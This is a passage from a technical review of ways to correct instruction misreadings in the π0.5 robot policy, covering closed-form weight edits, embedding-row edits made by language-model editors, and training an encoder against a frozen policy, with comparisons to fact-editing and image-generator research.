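This argument is limited because a trained edit can add a new mechanism without correcting the existing one. Edits to random heads may have succeeded partly because training can build a new mechanism in a small part of the model. The engineer still faces the same problem, since a repaired robot behaves the same way whether the edit corrected the old reading of "mug" or added a new one that overrides it.

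### Choosing components by what they do

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that this is because it measures effects only on the output. Recalling a fact takes at least two stages. Some MLP layers look up information about the subject, and later components extract the part needed to answer the question. Tracing tends to pick the extraction stage, so an edit there can stop the model from recalling a fact when asked one way but not when asked another way.

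They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and took the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly as the lookup stage. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give the athlete a different sport. For comparison, they made the same edit by fine-tuning layers chosen by causal tracing or random components, with the same number of trainable parameters. They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

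The difference appeared when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers then produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other selection. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the old information after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But the advantage depended on the task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, for example, most selections performed about equally well.

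These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Edits in many parts of a model may change an answer, but fewer of them last under new wording or further training. For a robot, this suggests editing the stage that connects "mug" with the object on the table.

It is hard to predict when choosing components this way will help. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning on people's corrections of a language-model agent with fine-tuning only the layers that causal tests identified. In a Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It corrected the agent slightly less well but did less damage to the model's existing abilities. The researchers wrote two rules to predict when the restricted version would succeed in other model families, and both failed.

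Knowing which components a behaviour uses may be more helpful for predicting side effects. In *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026), fine-tuning one reasoning pattern affected another more when the two shared more of their components. An engineer could check which other instructions share components with "mug" to judge which ones a repair of "mug" is likely to disturb.

### From facts to goals

The explanation based on overriding should also apply to robot policies, because it requires only that layers add to a shared total, as they do in the transformers inside VLAs. The location found for facts may not carry over, however. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research has used facts because they are convenient to test. That research therefore leaves open whether the same locations matter for other kinds of learning.

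Rules behave differently from facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced several forms of the same rules in GPT-J. Formulas and descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while instances of the rules peaked in layers 13 to 15, so the paper's method edits both groups of layers. A goal resembles a rule in that it has to produce suitable behaviour in many situations.

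The place of an edit may matter more for goals than for facts. A language model can retrieve a fact at a known word and use it for a single answer. An edit to a late layer can then replace "Seattle" with "Paris" using little information about the rest of the sentence, because "Paris" is the desired answer every time. A robot's goal must govern every later action, and the right action depends on where things are. If the robot reaches for a bowl instead of a mug, a late-layer edit that moves its hand 10 centimetres to the left corrects the choice only if the mug is 10 centimetres to the left of the bowl. An edit to an earlier layer could change which object the policy treats as the target, and the later layers could then compute the movement.

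Whether a repair works can also depend on the stage at which it is computed. Park and Jo found that one-word edits worked well in models that fill in masked words, but that edits with longer answers deteriorated much more than in ordinary language models. They had computed each edit with the whole answer masked, but the model fills in a longer answer over several steps, so later steps start from a partly completed answer. Including partly completed answers when computing the edit restored much of the performance. A robot policy has a similar problem, because the scene changes as the arm moves. A correction computed from the moment before the robot reaches for a mug may not work once the robot is holding it.

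### Moving one correction around the network

To test whether location matters for goals, an experiment has to vary where the edit is made and keep its content fixed. The researcher can do this by using the same failing instruction, known-good instruction, recorded moments and method of computing the edit for every component. Each component then receives a change meant to make its output under the failing instruction match its output under the known-good one. Copying the same numbers into each place wouldn't work, because the backbone and the action expert use different vectors. Abbas and Seraj (2026) make such a comparison in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, although the size of the change differs by place.

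A larger edit may do more damage wherever it is made, so size needs its own control. A random edit of the same size at each place would show how much of the damage comes from size alone. Training the best edit possible at each place, with the same number of adjustable parameters, would also help. Otherwise, a poor result may only mean that the method is poorly suited to that component, as happened with the random attention heads.

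The researcher should record the tracing effect at each place before making any edits, then score every version on new scenes, new wordings and other tasks. The experiment has to cover many different misreadings, because a single error could show that one place is better to repair than another, but not whether tracing predicts the better place.

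## Can a misreading be corrected by editing only the weights that read the instruction?

Two preprints from November 2026 test this directly on π0.5 in simulation. Abbas and Seraj corrected the model's misreading of one sentence, then tried the same repair in other parts of the network. Zhang, Wang and Lin, in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, changed only the vectors that represent individual words at the network's input. Both teams raised the robot's success rate without changing the action expert.

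Both studies are examples of weight-space programming, in which a general-purpose language model inspects another network's weights and rewrites some of them without gradient training. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026, according to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026). In one of their demonstrations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to repeat its reasoning until it ran out of room to answer. Changing 131,072 of its about 800 million parameters raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to the technology site iXBT in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026). A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in this way, brought no significant gain because its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local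 cause.

The Qwen edit removed an obstacle to something the model could already do. Misreading a goal is the same kind of obstacle, so it is a natural candidate for a similar edit.

### The cube and the banana

Abbas and Seraj tested a version of π0.5, trained on a large collection of robot recordings called DROID, on 16 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. One task's instruction was "put the cube then the banana in the bowl". The policy succeeded in 9 of 64 episodes. It went for the cube first in 63 of the 64, but typically lifted it a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl. When the cube did reach the bowl first, the policy completed the task about seven times in nine, so it had the necessary skills.

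A dropped cube looks like a grasping failure, so the researchers tested whether the wording of the instruction was responsible. They took 21 recorded moments when the policy was about to release the cube too early and replayed each with the same images, joint positions and random noise, changing only the instruction. When they renamed the cube, the policy still let go in all 21 cases. When they moved the phrase "in the bowl" next to the word for the cube, it let go in only one to three.

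Abbas and Seraj conclude that the policy had attached "in the bowl" to the wrong object, so that while it held the cube, it treated the banana as what belonged in the bowl. This fits the pattern in one of the backbone's attention heads, where 0.69 of the attention from the destination words went to the noun beside them and 0.02 to the first noun.

A result from a separate editing session fits this explanation less well. The session replayed six moments at which the policy was correctly holding the cube, but with the instruction "Put the banana in the bowl". The policy kept hold of the cube in five of them. If it had been holding the cube only because it assigned the cube to the bowl, it should have let go. Six moments are too few to be conclusive, but whether the policy keeps holding the cube may depend on more than which object it assigns to the bowl.

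The error does depend on the wording. With unchanged weights and the same starting conditions, the policy succeeded in 3 of 32 episodes under the original instruction and in 22 of 32 under the researchers' known-good instruction, "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl."

### Writing the effect of a rewording into the weights

The repair makes the network process the original instruction the same way it processes the known-good one. Abbas and Seraj call the method closed-form instruction distillation. "Closed-form" means that a single formula gives the new weights, so no training loop is needed.

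The edit covers 17 of the backbone's 18 layers and changes one matrix in each, the last one in the layer's MLP. This matrix takes in 16,384 numbers for each token and produces the 2,048 numbers that the MLP adds to the token's running total. The change to it is

Δ*W* = *K*ᵀ(*KK*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹*V*

- *K* has 72 rows, called keys. Each is the input that the matrix receives at one position under the original instruction, averaged over six of the premature releases.
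- *V* also has 72 rows. Each is the difference between what the layer adds to the running total at that position under the known-good instruction and what it adds under the original one.
- *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number, one thousandth of the keys' average squared length. It stops the update from becoming very large in order to fit every row exactly.

With a single key *k* and a single value *v*, the formula reduces to Δ*W* = *k*ᵀ*v* / (|*k*|² + λ). If the matrix later receives some input *x*, its output changes by

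*x*Δ*W* = [(*x* · *k*) / (|*k*|² + λ)] *v*

How much of *v* the layer adds depends on how closely *x* resembles *k*, from 99.9% when they are equal to nothing when they are at right angles. The edit therefore acts on any input that resembles the stored ones, whatever the user has asked for, without testing for the original sentence.

Of the 72 positions, 32 are regions of the two camera images, and the other 40 hold the marker that opens the input, the label "Task:" and the robot's joint positions. The words of the request are not included. Because all 72 positions exist under both wordings, the researchers can subtract one run from the other.

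In the replays, the edited policy no longer let go in any of the 21 recorded cases. It also behaved as before in 9 moments when it had been carrying the cube correctly and 19 when it had been fetching the banana. In 128 new episodes, the edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106, fixing 81 failures and causing 2 new ones.

As a control, the researchers built an update that matched the real edit's size in each layer but had random directions. It scored 9 of 64, no better than the unedited policy, which scored 13 and 9 in two runs from the same starts. The real edit scored 50 from those starts, and the unedited policy scored 57 when given the known-good instruction. The edit therefore produced most of the improvement that rewording the instruction did, and the remaining difference may be chance.

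The change was confined to the backbone, but it altered 450 million stored values, or 13.4% of the policy. A reduced version, which used only the image regions and nine of the layers, raised successes from 19 to 102 of 128. An engineer can store this version as 5.3 million numbers, although applying it still alters 248 million weights. In a direct comparison on new starts, the policy completed 41 of 64 episodes with the reduced edit and 55 with the full one.

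The researchers also turned the procedure into a tool that picks the failed moments by rule. On new practice episodes for the same task, its edit raised successes from 8 to 36 of 64. The gain was smaller than with the hand-built edits, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on someone choosing the right six moments.

### Effects on other requests

Abbas and Seraj then ran the full edit, unchanged, on the other 15 tasks. Successes at picking up a pair of eyeglasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64, and successes at putting the cube to the left of the bowl rose from 8 to 36 of 64. They found no significant change on the other 13 tasks, including putting the cube to the right of the bowl, which stayed at 0 of 32.

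These gains show that the edit did something other than correct one reading. Picking up eyeglasses involves no bowl and no second object, so attaching "in the bowl" to the right noun cannot help with it. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the edit strengthens a general signal that the object in the gripper is the one to carry, so the policy holds on for longer. Successful eyeglasses episodes did take longer with the edit, averaging 224 steps compared with 158 without it.

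The formula makes it plausible that the edit also affects other requests. The known-good wording shifts the vectors for the image regions by only 2% to 4% of their length, so two requests in the same scene may produce very similar inputs to the edited matrices and therefore receive nearly the same correction. Different scenes with the same robot arm may also be similar enough to receive part of it. A direct test would be to keep the cube, the banana and the bowl in place and give the edited policy a task that requires putting the cube down elsewhere.

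Nobody predicted that the edit would help with "left" and not with "right". An engineer using this method would therefore have to test many other requests before trusting the edited robot with them.

### The same correction in other parts of the policy

If the edit only strengthened a tendency to keep holding, an edit close to the gripper command should work about as well. Abbas and Seraj tested this by using the same six moments and the same known-good instruction to build the correction into different parts of the policy: the MLPs of the action expert, the backbone and the action expert together, and the action head, which is the final matrix that turns the expert's vectors into arm movements and a gripper command.

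They also included an edit to the action head that Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, had designed on its own in another session, without access to the distillation results. The edit contains a gate that switches the correction on only when the network's internal state resembles a premature release.

The first two columns of results come from 64 new starts on the cube-and-banana task. The other columns come from 32 starts on each of the two tasks that had improved. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination.

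| Part edited | Cube placed in bowl | Whole task completed | Eyeglasses picked up | Cube put left of bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17/64 | 5/64 | 14/32 | 4/32 |
| backbone | 60/64 | 55/64 | 25/32 | 20/32 |
| backbone, reduced edit | 50/64 | 41/64 | – | – |
| backbone and action expert | 56/64 | 43/64 | – | – |
| action expert | 27/64 | 20/64 | 11/32 | 2/32 |
| action head, no gate | 0/64 | 0/64 | – | – |
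| action head, with gate | 40/64 | 30/64 | 12/32 | 1/32 |

The backbone edit did best on every task, repairing 50 episodes without breaking any. The action-expert edit repaired 20 and broke 5. In 52% of its episodes, the robot closed its gripper in the first sequence of actions, before reaching anything.

The ungated edit to the action head did this in 94% of episodes and never succeeded. At that point in the network, the two instructions differ by little more than "close the gripper". The edit pushed the gripper towards closing by 1.09 units at the premature releases and by 1.10 when the hand was approaching the banana and needed to be open. With the gate, the push was 1.46 at the premature releases and only 0.15 at the approach. A late edit therefore has to specify when the correction applies, whereas after an edit to the backbone the later layers still determine the timing.

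In the experiment, the action expert could use a corrected reading without any change to its own weights. This answers the earlier worry that the later parts of a jointly trained network may have adapted to the encoder's mistakes. The backbone edit produced between 104% and 114% of the change that the known-good instruction makes in each layer of the expert, measured at the six moments used to build the edit.

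The evidence that the backbone is the only right place to edit is weaker. The action expert multiplies the output of each MLP by factors that are often close to zero, so an edit there has to be very large to have any effect. The typical change was 99% of the size of the existing weights, compared with 1.7% in the backbone. The edit to the expert may have done poorly because it was so large, and the researchers ran the random control of equal size only for the backbone. They also didn't edit the attention weights that the expert uses to read the backbone's vectors, so the experiment doesn't test a repair of the direct pathway.

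The gated edit also shows that a misreading can be partly corrected far from where the network reads the goal. Changing 1,024 values in the last matrix achieved half of the backbone edit's gain. This agrees with research on editing facts, where edits often work in places that tracing doesn't pick out. The backbone edit differs in that it repaired more episodes and helped with two other tasks. All of this evidence comes from one task and one pair of wordings.

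Choosing an edit by its replay results alone can be misleading. Editing the backbone and the action expert together matched the known-good instruction most closely in the replays, but in full episodes it completed 43 tasks, while editing the backbone alone completed 55. Most of the loss came at the banana step, which was not among the moments used to build the edit.

### Why the image vectors carry the correction

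Within the backbone, the correction works mainly through the vectors for the camera images. When Abbas and Seraj built the edit from only the 32 image regions, the policy did not let go of the cube in any of the 21 replays. When they used only the 40 other positions, it still let go in 13.

The researchers hypothesize that the network encodes its interpretation of the request in these vectors, and that the action expert uses them to determine whether to keep holding. This fits Shi and colleagues' blocked-attention experiments on LIBERO-Goal.

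The amount of attention would have been a poor guide to the right positions. The action expert gave 13% to 44% of its attention to the image vectors and 33% to 58% to the vectors for the instruction and the joint positions. The researchers also tried an obvious direction for the edit. They found an axis in the image vectors that distinguished wordings about the cube from wordings about the banana, and pushed the vectors along it. The policy still let go in all 21 replays, so the decision to release didn't depend on that axis.

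In π0.5, reading the goal includes marking the picture with what the request is about. This happens after the network has encoded the words, and it uses the weights that process the picture. An engineer can edit the backbone without changing the action expert, but this evidence suggests that the backbone has no separate set of weights used only for reading instructions.

### Moving the vectors for single words

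The embedding table is the only part of the backbone whose weights are used only for words. It holds one vector per token, and the network looks up each token of the instruction in it before any other processing. In π0.5 the table has 257,152 rows of 2,048 numbers. Zhang, Wang and Lin edited only this table, in a copy of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO.

The copy could do its tasks when given the standard instructions but often failed when the wording changed. Told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate, although it could turn on the stove when given the usual wording. GPT-6 Astra edited the copy. It could read the weights, do calculations and request practice runs in the simulator up to 50 times. It was not allowed to use gradient training and was not given a list of synonyms.

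From the failures, Astra picked out words such as "cooker", "basin" and "fermented", which led the policy to the wrong task. It left alone every token that occurs in the standard instructions, and moved the rows for the problem words towards those for familiar ones:

*E*′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)*E*ᵢ + αᵢ*Ē*ᵢ

Here *E*ᵢ is the original row for word *i*, and *Ē*ᵢ is the row for its destination, or the average of their rows if there are several destinations. The strength αᵢ sets how far the row moves. The row for "cooker" moved all the way to "stove" (α = 1), and the row for "drinking" moved three quarters of the way to "mug". "Dairy" could refer to several things in these scenes, so its row moved halfway to the average of "cheese", "milk" and "butter".

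Three independent sessions each produced an edit, which was tested on 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen. The unedited policy succeeded on 86.3% of them, and edits of 18, 20 and 65 rows raised this to 89.4%, 88.0% and 92.0%. The largest edit, which changed less than 0.004% of the policy's parameters, turned 48 failures into successes and 4 successes into failures.

An edited word occurred in 335 of the instructions, and success on these rose from 74.3% to 87.5%. None of the other 430 outcomes changed, because the network never looks up the altered rows when it processes those instructions. This edit therefore confines its effects much better than the distilled edit does. Instructions that contain an edited word can still get worse, and all four that went from success to failure were of this kind. In one, the policy put a "rounded container" on an "upper storage unit" before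 the edit but failed to do so afterwards.

Most of the gain came from the hardest rewordings, which replace the names of both objects and actions with descriptions. Success on these rose from 104 to 136 of 174. An earlier test of the same edit on 200 instructions found no significant improvement, with 181 successes before the edit and 185 after. However, that test included only 19 failures that an edit could repair. The larger test used a single random seed.

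In one control, moving the same 65 rows by the same distances in random directions gave 85.2%, slightly below the unedited policy. In the other, replacing each row completely with its destination, as a dictionary of synonyms would, gave 90.5%, which was not significantly different from Astra's 92.0% (*p* = 0.06). The useful part was therefore identifying which words the policy handled badly and what they should mean. The carefully chosen strengths may also have helped, but the data don't establish this.

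These errors could have arisen in the embedding table or in later layers. Zhang, Wang and Lin point out that the pretrained language model may have already represented the words correctly, in which case fine-tuning on a few fixed sentences left later layers unable to handle their vectors. The mug example had the same ambiguity.

A replay of "activate the cooktop" suggests that the edit corrected the robot's actions without restoring a normal reading of the instruction. One of the smaller edits brought the predicted movements much closer to those for a standard request to heat the stove, reducing the distance from 2.41 to 0.42. But the backbone's final language vectors ended up more than three times as far from those for the standard request as before.

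### Failures that edits did not repair

Abbas and Seraj also tried to edit away failures of other kinds, with little success. They sorted the failures themselves, without an independent rater.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The arm goes for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face instead of the yellow block | 28/64 | 21/64 with each of three edits |
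| Missing skill | The arm never turns its wrist and grips well enough to lift a flat box | 0/64 | none with ten edits |
| Contact physics | A mustard bottle slips out of a grip on its cap | 13/64 | 13/64 |
| Gripper threshold | Commands to open and close lie near the cut-off, over seven tasks | 117/240 | 117/240 |

The perception failure comes closest to a misread goal, because the arm goes to the wrong object. The backbone distinguished the yellow block from the Rubik's cube well, but the action expert barely used the distinction. Strengthening the signal didn't help, and it suppressed the policy's useful behavior of backing away after touching the wrong object. No rewording of the instruction changed where the arm went, so there was no successful run to copy.

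A gripper failure in another task shows the limit of correcting a single decision. When stacking three cubes, the policy often closed its empty gripper above the first two. A gated edit reduced these mistakes from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, because the policy still could not place the third cube precisely.

From these results, Abbas and Seraj conclude that an engineer should edit when some input already makes the network do the right thing, and train when none does. They also gave seven independent Claude Opus sessions one task each. Only the session with the cube and banana task produced an edit that passed the final test, raising successes from 11 to 27 out of 64. That task was also the only one known to have a good rewording.

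The rule is sound advice for distillation, which has nothing to copy without a successful input, but it is less convincing as a limit on editing in general. One of the seven sessions worked on putting the mustard in the left bin. In replays with the instruction "left", 8 of 32 carries went to the left and 16 to the right. The editor found two units in the first layer that respond only to the word "left" and strengthened their output. The robot then carried the bottle to the left in 30 of 32 episodes. Overall success rose only from 8 to 11 of 64 because the bottle kept slipping, so a test that counts only completed tasks would miss the improvement in how the robot read the instruction.

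Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, found a clearer exception. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to edit π0.5's action expert and correct recurring physical failures, such as a gripper that hovers above a bell without pressing it. Claude repurposed neurons that were almost never active so that they responded to the stuck state and added a corrective movement. Each edit changed about 6,000 parameters. Success rose from 87.3% to 96.7% at pressing the bell, from 56.5% to 70.5% at hitting a block with a hammer, and from 67.7% to 84.4% at putting objects in a basket. Random edits of the same size had no consistent effect, and reversing the bell edit made the robot hover more often. Edits for two other tasks brought no significant gain.

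These repairs did not need an instruction already known to work, so the advice to train whenever no input works is too broad. None of Abbas and Seraj's tasks included a failure of this type. But a stuck gripper is easier to fix with a late edit than a misread goal, because a gripper above the bell always has to move down.

The remaining evidence concerns cases where the model acts on the scene instead of the instructed goal. Zhang, Wang and Lin ran 13 further sessions on other problems, including changed camera angles, recovery from failed grasps, and scenes with moved objects or new tasks. Astra rejected its edit in 12 of them. The one edit it kept raised success from 48.0% to 48.7%, a difference well within chance. Two of the rejected edits showed gains of 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points over a whole test set, but neither had passed Astra's own checks.

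In the scenes with moved objects or new tasks, π0.5 often carried out the scene's original task, much as it did when Jiang and colleagues changed the request. After the only edit tested there, successes went from 84 to 82 of 300 with moved objects and from 79 to 85 of 300 with new tasks. So far, the successful edits have corrected how the policy responds to particular words, but none has made it follow an instruction that it otherwise ignores in favour of the scene. A limited number of failed attempts can't prove that such an edit is impossible.

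### Rewording the instruction instead

If an instruction is already known to work, the user could give that instruction instead of editing the weights. In the results above, rewording worked at least as well as the distilled edit, succeeding in 57 of 64 episodes compared with 50 for the edit. Rewording also leaves the weights unchanged, affects no other request, and is easy to undo.

When α = 1 and there is one destination, the embedding edit makes *E*′ᵢ exactly the row for the destination word. The network then receives the same numbers as if someone had typed "stove" instead of "cooker", so it must behave the same way. The full-replacement control is therefore the same as a program that substitutes words before the policy reads them, except for the few words with several destinations. This control achieved most of the gain. Zhang, Wang and Lin acknowledge that they have not shown their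 edit to be better than rewriting the prompt.

In one case, changing the instruction text helped far more than editing the weights. FastWAM, the world-action model, succeeded in 102 of 210 episodes (49%) when the instructions included technical labels for the scene, such as the camera position, and in 147 (70%) when the labels were removed. The best weight edit for making the network ignore the labels raised success from 47.7% to 51.3% on a larger test, and Astra withdrew that edit.

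An edit is more attractive when nobody controls the wording. Members of a household who have always said "cooker" will keep saying it, and a robot's instructions may come from another program that its owner can't change. Even then, a small language model could translate each request into the policy's standard phrases. It could use context, which an edited row cannot. Astra moved "round" halfway to "bowl", and the shift applies in every sentence, including one about a round plate. The translator would add delay and could make mistakes, and neither team tested one.

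Writing an instruction's effect into the weights may also make the correction less flexible. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had language models write the effect of worked examples into a weaker model, so that it could do a task without seeing them. The edited models were as accurate as models given the examples in the prompt, but they did worse when the wording changed. A distilled robot edit could have the same problem, because it stores the difference between two specific sentences at a few moments.

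If only one sentence fails, rewording it is a better repair than editing the weights. Editing is more useful when many people phrase requests in their own ways and the policy misreads some of their words. But a developer could also collect the failing phrases and train the backbone on them, and neither study compared its edits with that training.

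## Can the goal-reading component be retrained while the rest stays frozen?

A developer who has collected phrases that a robot misreads can also correct the misreadings by ordinary training. The developer pairs each phrase with recordings of the right behaviour, freezes the policy *f*, and trains only the encoder *e*. This takes more data and computing time than a weight edit, but the developer doesn't need to know the correct goal vectors in advance.

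The frozen policy learned to respond to the vectors that the old encoder produced, and it may respond badly to vectors unlike any of those. Retraining the encoder therefore has to change the faulty vectors into ones that make the policy do the right thing, while leaving the other vectors roughly as they were.

### Training through a frozen policy

The training algorithm can still work backwards through the frozen weights. If *L* is the loss, *a* the action, *z* = *e*(*g*) the goal vector and θ the encoder's weights, the chain rule gives

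∂*L*/∂θ = (∂*L*/∂*a*) · (∂*a*/∂*z*) · (∂*z*/∂θ)

The middle factor comes from the frozen policy. It measures how much the action changes when the goal vector changes, so the encoder receives corrections only in directions the policy responds to. Freezing the policy also removes most of the freedom to choose the transformation *T*. During end-to-end training, rotating the goal vectors made no difference as long as the policy learned to undo the rotation. A frozen policy can't learn to do this, so the encoder has to express goals in the coordinates fixed by the policy's weights.

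Even so, the loss can lead the encoder to a vector that makes the robot choose the right object but grasp it badly. In the separate-vector network, "mug" is at (0, 0, 1) and the robot wrongly fetches the bowl. Suppose the policy scores the vessel by the first coordinate and the bowl by the sum of the other two, then fetches the object with the higher score. Training would raise the first coordinate and lower the others, and at (0.4, −0.4, 0.6) the vessel would score higher by 0.2. But the grasping component reads the same vector, and it may behave unpredictably because no word had a negative coordinate during the original training. The loss would penalise a bad grasp only if it covered the whole movement rather than just the choice of object.

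If the policy ignores the goal vector completely, the gradient reaching the encoder is zero and the encoder learns nothing. If the policy uses the vector slightly, training may push the vector's values to extremes. Suppose the scene contributes 1 point in favour of the usual object, and the goal contributes 0.05 times a coordinate that normally lies between −1 and 1. That coordinate would have to exceed 20 before the robot chose differently, and the frozen part of the policy has never received such a value.

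Instructions also share the encoder's weights, so a training step that moves the vector for "mug" also moves those for similar requests, much as the distilled edit acted on any input that resembled the stored ones. Mixing in recordings of requests that the robot already handles well can protect them, because the loss on these recordings rises when a change in their vectors makes the frozen policy act differently.

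### Penalties on drift

When the old recordings are missing or cover too few requests, the developer can add a penalty for moving away from the original network. One version, called L2-SP, measures the distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, write the resulting loss as

*L*(θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θ₀|²

where λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. A related method sets a maximum distance and, whenever training carries the weights beyond it, moves them straight back to the limit. Both methods work without any extra data, but distance between weights is a rough guide to behaviour. Abbas and Seraj's random edit, for instance, was as large as their real one but did not help.

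For a goal encoder, it makes more sense to penalise changes in its output. With *e*₀ for the original encoder, the added term is

λ Σ |*e*(*h*, *s*) − *e*₀(*h*, *s*)|²

summed over requests *h* and situations *s* that should stay as they were. This keeps the frozen policy's inputs in the range it knows, and it needs only instructions and images, without recordings of correct movements. It is stricter than necessary, since it also penalises changes that the policy would ignore.

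A third option is to compare the whole network's final predictions with those of a frozen copy. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) does this while retraining the last few blocks of an image generator to produce pixels directly. The early layers stay frozen, so the two copies can share one pass through them. In a robot repair, the retrained part would come before the frozen part, so the developer would have to run most of the network twice.

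Sometimes developers retrain the rest of the model too. *EVLF* (2026), a method for generating compact sets of training images, mixes text information into the image vectors before they reach a pretrained denoising network. The mixed vectors can differ from those the network learned to handle, so in some cases the method also fine-tunes the network, which improves stability. The equivalent for a robot would be to adapt the action expert to the new encoder. That may make the repair work, but it would also change the part of the policy that the developer had already tested.

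### Matching the trained layers to the fault

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave the best-known early evidence that training one part of a model can work better than training all of it. The researchers took image classifiers, changed the data in various ways, and fine-tuned one block of layers at a time on a small set of new examples. Which block worked best depended on the kind of change. The table gives accuracy on the new data.

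| What changed | Dataset | Best part to train | No training | All layers trained | Best single part trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | CIFAR-10-C | first block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Image quality | ImageNet-C | first block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Subtypes within each class | Living-17 | middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Subtypes within each class | Entity-30 | middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
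| Labels reversed | CIFAR-Flip | last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Misleading cue no longer reliable | Waterbirds | last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| Misleading cue no longer reliable | CelebA | last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

Many of these gains are small, and the advantage on corrupted images shrank as the researchers supplied more training examples. The last two rows are the most relevant to robots. In those datasets the original classifier had learned a shortcut, such as associating hair colour with gender in photographs of faces, and training the last layer worked best. By analogy, a robot that has learned to rely on the scene may need a change near its output, where it weighs one cue against another, although nobody has shown that the result carries over to robots.

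Lee and colleagues also damaged a network by adding noise to the weights of one part, then tried to restore it by training each part in turn. Each column below shows a different damaged part.

| Part trained | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
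| third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| all parts | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Training the damaged part always restored accuracy to about 92%. Location mattered far more here than in the research on editing facts, but noise throughout a block is a much cruder fault than one misread word. In the last column, however, training the third block also compensated fully for damage to the last layer.

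A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer is retrained. It computes *v*ᵀφ(*Bx*), where *B* and *v* are the weights of its first and last layers and φ sets negative numbers to zero. If every input is multiplied by an invertible matrix *A*, replacing *B* with *BA*⁻¹ exactly undoes the change, while changing only *v* may not be enough. If the desired output is multiplied by a constant, rescaling *v* is enough, but changing only *B* may not be. For example, if the constant is negative and all the weights in *v* are positive, the desired output can be negative, but no choice of *B* will make the network's output negative. Similarly, retraining the encoder cannot make a frozen policy produce a movement that it doesn't produce for any goal vector.

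Lee and colleagues also proved that training both layers on too few examples can be worse than training only the first. In their construction, the last layer changes to fit the new examples and then no longer matches the first layer on inputs those examples don't cover. Freezing one side prevents this mismatch, which is another case of the boundary problem.

A developer can find the right part by training each block separately and comparing the results on held-out data, which takes one training run per block. A rule that needs less compute gives a higher learning rate to parameters whose gradients are large relative to their own size. It matched or beat training all layers on all seven datasets, and in the damaged networks it gave the most weight to the damaged block. But gradients measure where a change would lower the loss, so in a robot policy the rule might favor the action expert even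 if the encoder had misread the goal.

### Repairing the text encoder of an image generator

Text-to-image generators offer a cleaner test than robots, because many have a separate text encoder. In Stable Diffusion, a pretrained encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into vectors. A second network, the denoiser, refines random noise in steps into an image that fits those vectors. People who adapt such a model typically train the denoiser and leave the text encoder unchanged, according to *Match & Choose* (2025).

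*Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach. It studied prompts such as "a red book and a yellow vase", where the generator often gives an object the wrong colour. This resembles π0.5's error with the cube and the banana.

The researchers first checked whether the denoiser could draw the right scene given better vectors. For each prompt, they started from CLIP's vectors and trained the vectors themselves, computing the loss through the frozen denoiser. A vision-language model then scored how well the images matched the prompt, from 0 to 1. With the trained vectors, Stable Diffusion 1.4's score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colours, from 0.43 to 0.73 for textures and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shapes. Because the researchers fitted each set of vectors to images of a single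 prompt, the vectors may also have stored details of those images.

A usable repair has to produce good vectors for prompts in general. Zarei and colleagues placed one trainable linear layer between the encoder and the denoiser. It replaces the vector of each word *c*ᵢ with

*c*′ᵢ = *W*ᵀ[*c*ᵢ₋ₛ, …, *c*ᵢ, …, *c*ᵢ₊ₛ] + *b*

where the brackets join the vectors of the word and its *s* neighbours on each side. A noun's new vector can therefore take in more of the adjective beside it. Only *W* and *b* change in training, and CLIP and the denoiser stay frozen.

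The table compares this layer with the original models and with GORS, a method that fine-tunes the generator itself. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and a dash marks a missing value.

| Model | Colours | Textures | Shapes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 24.33 |
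| with the added layer | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 25.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 23.27 |
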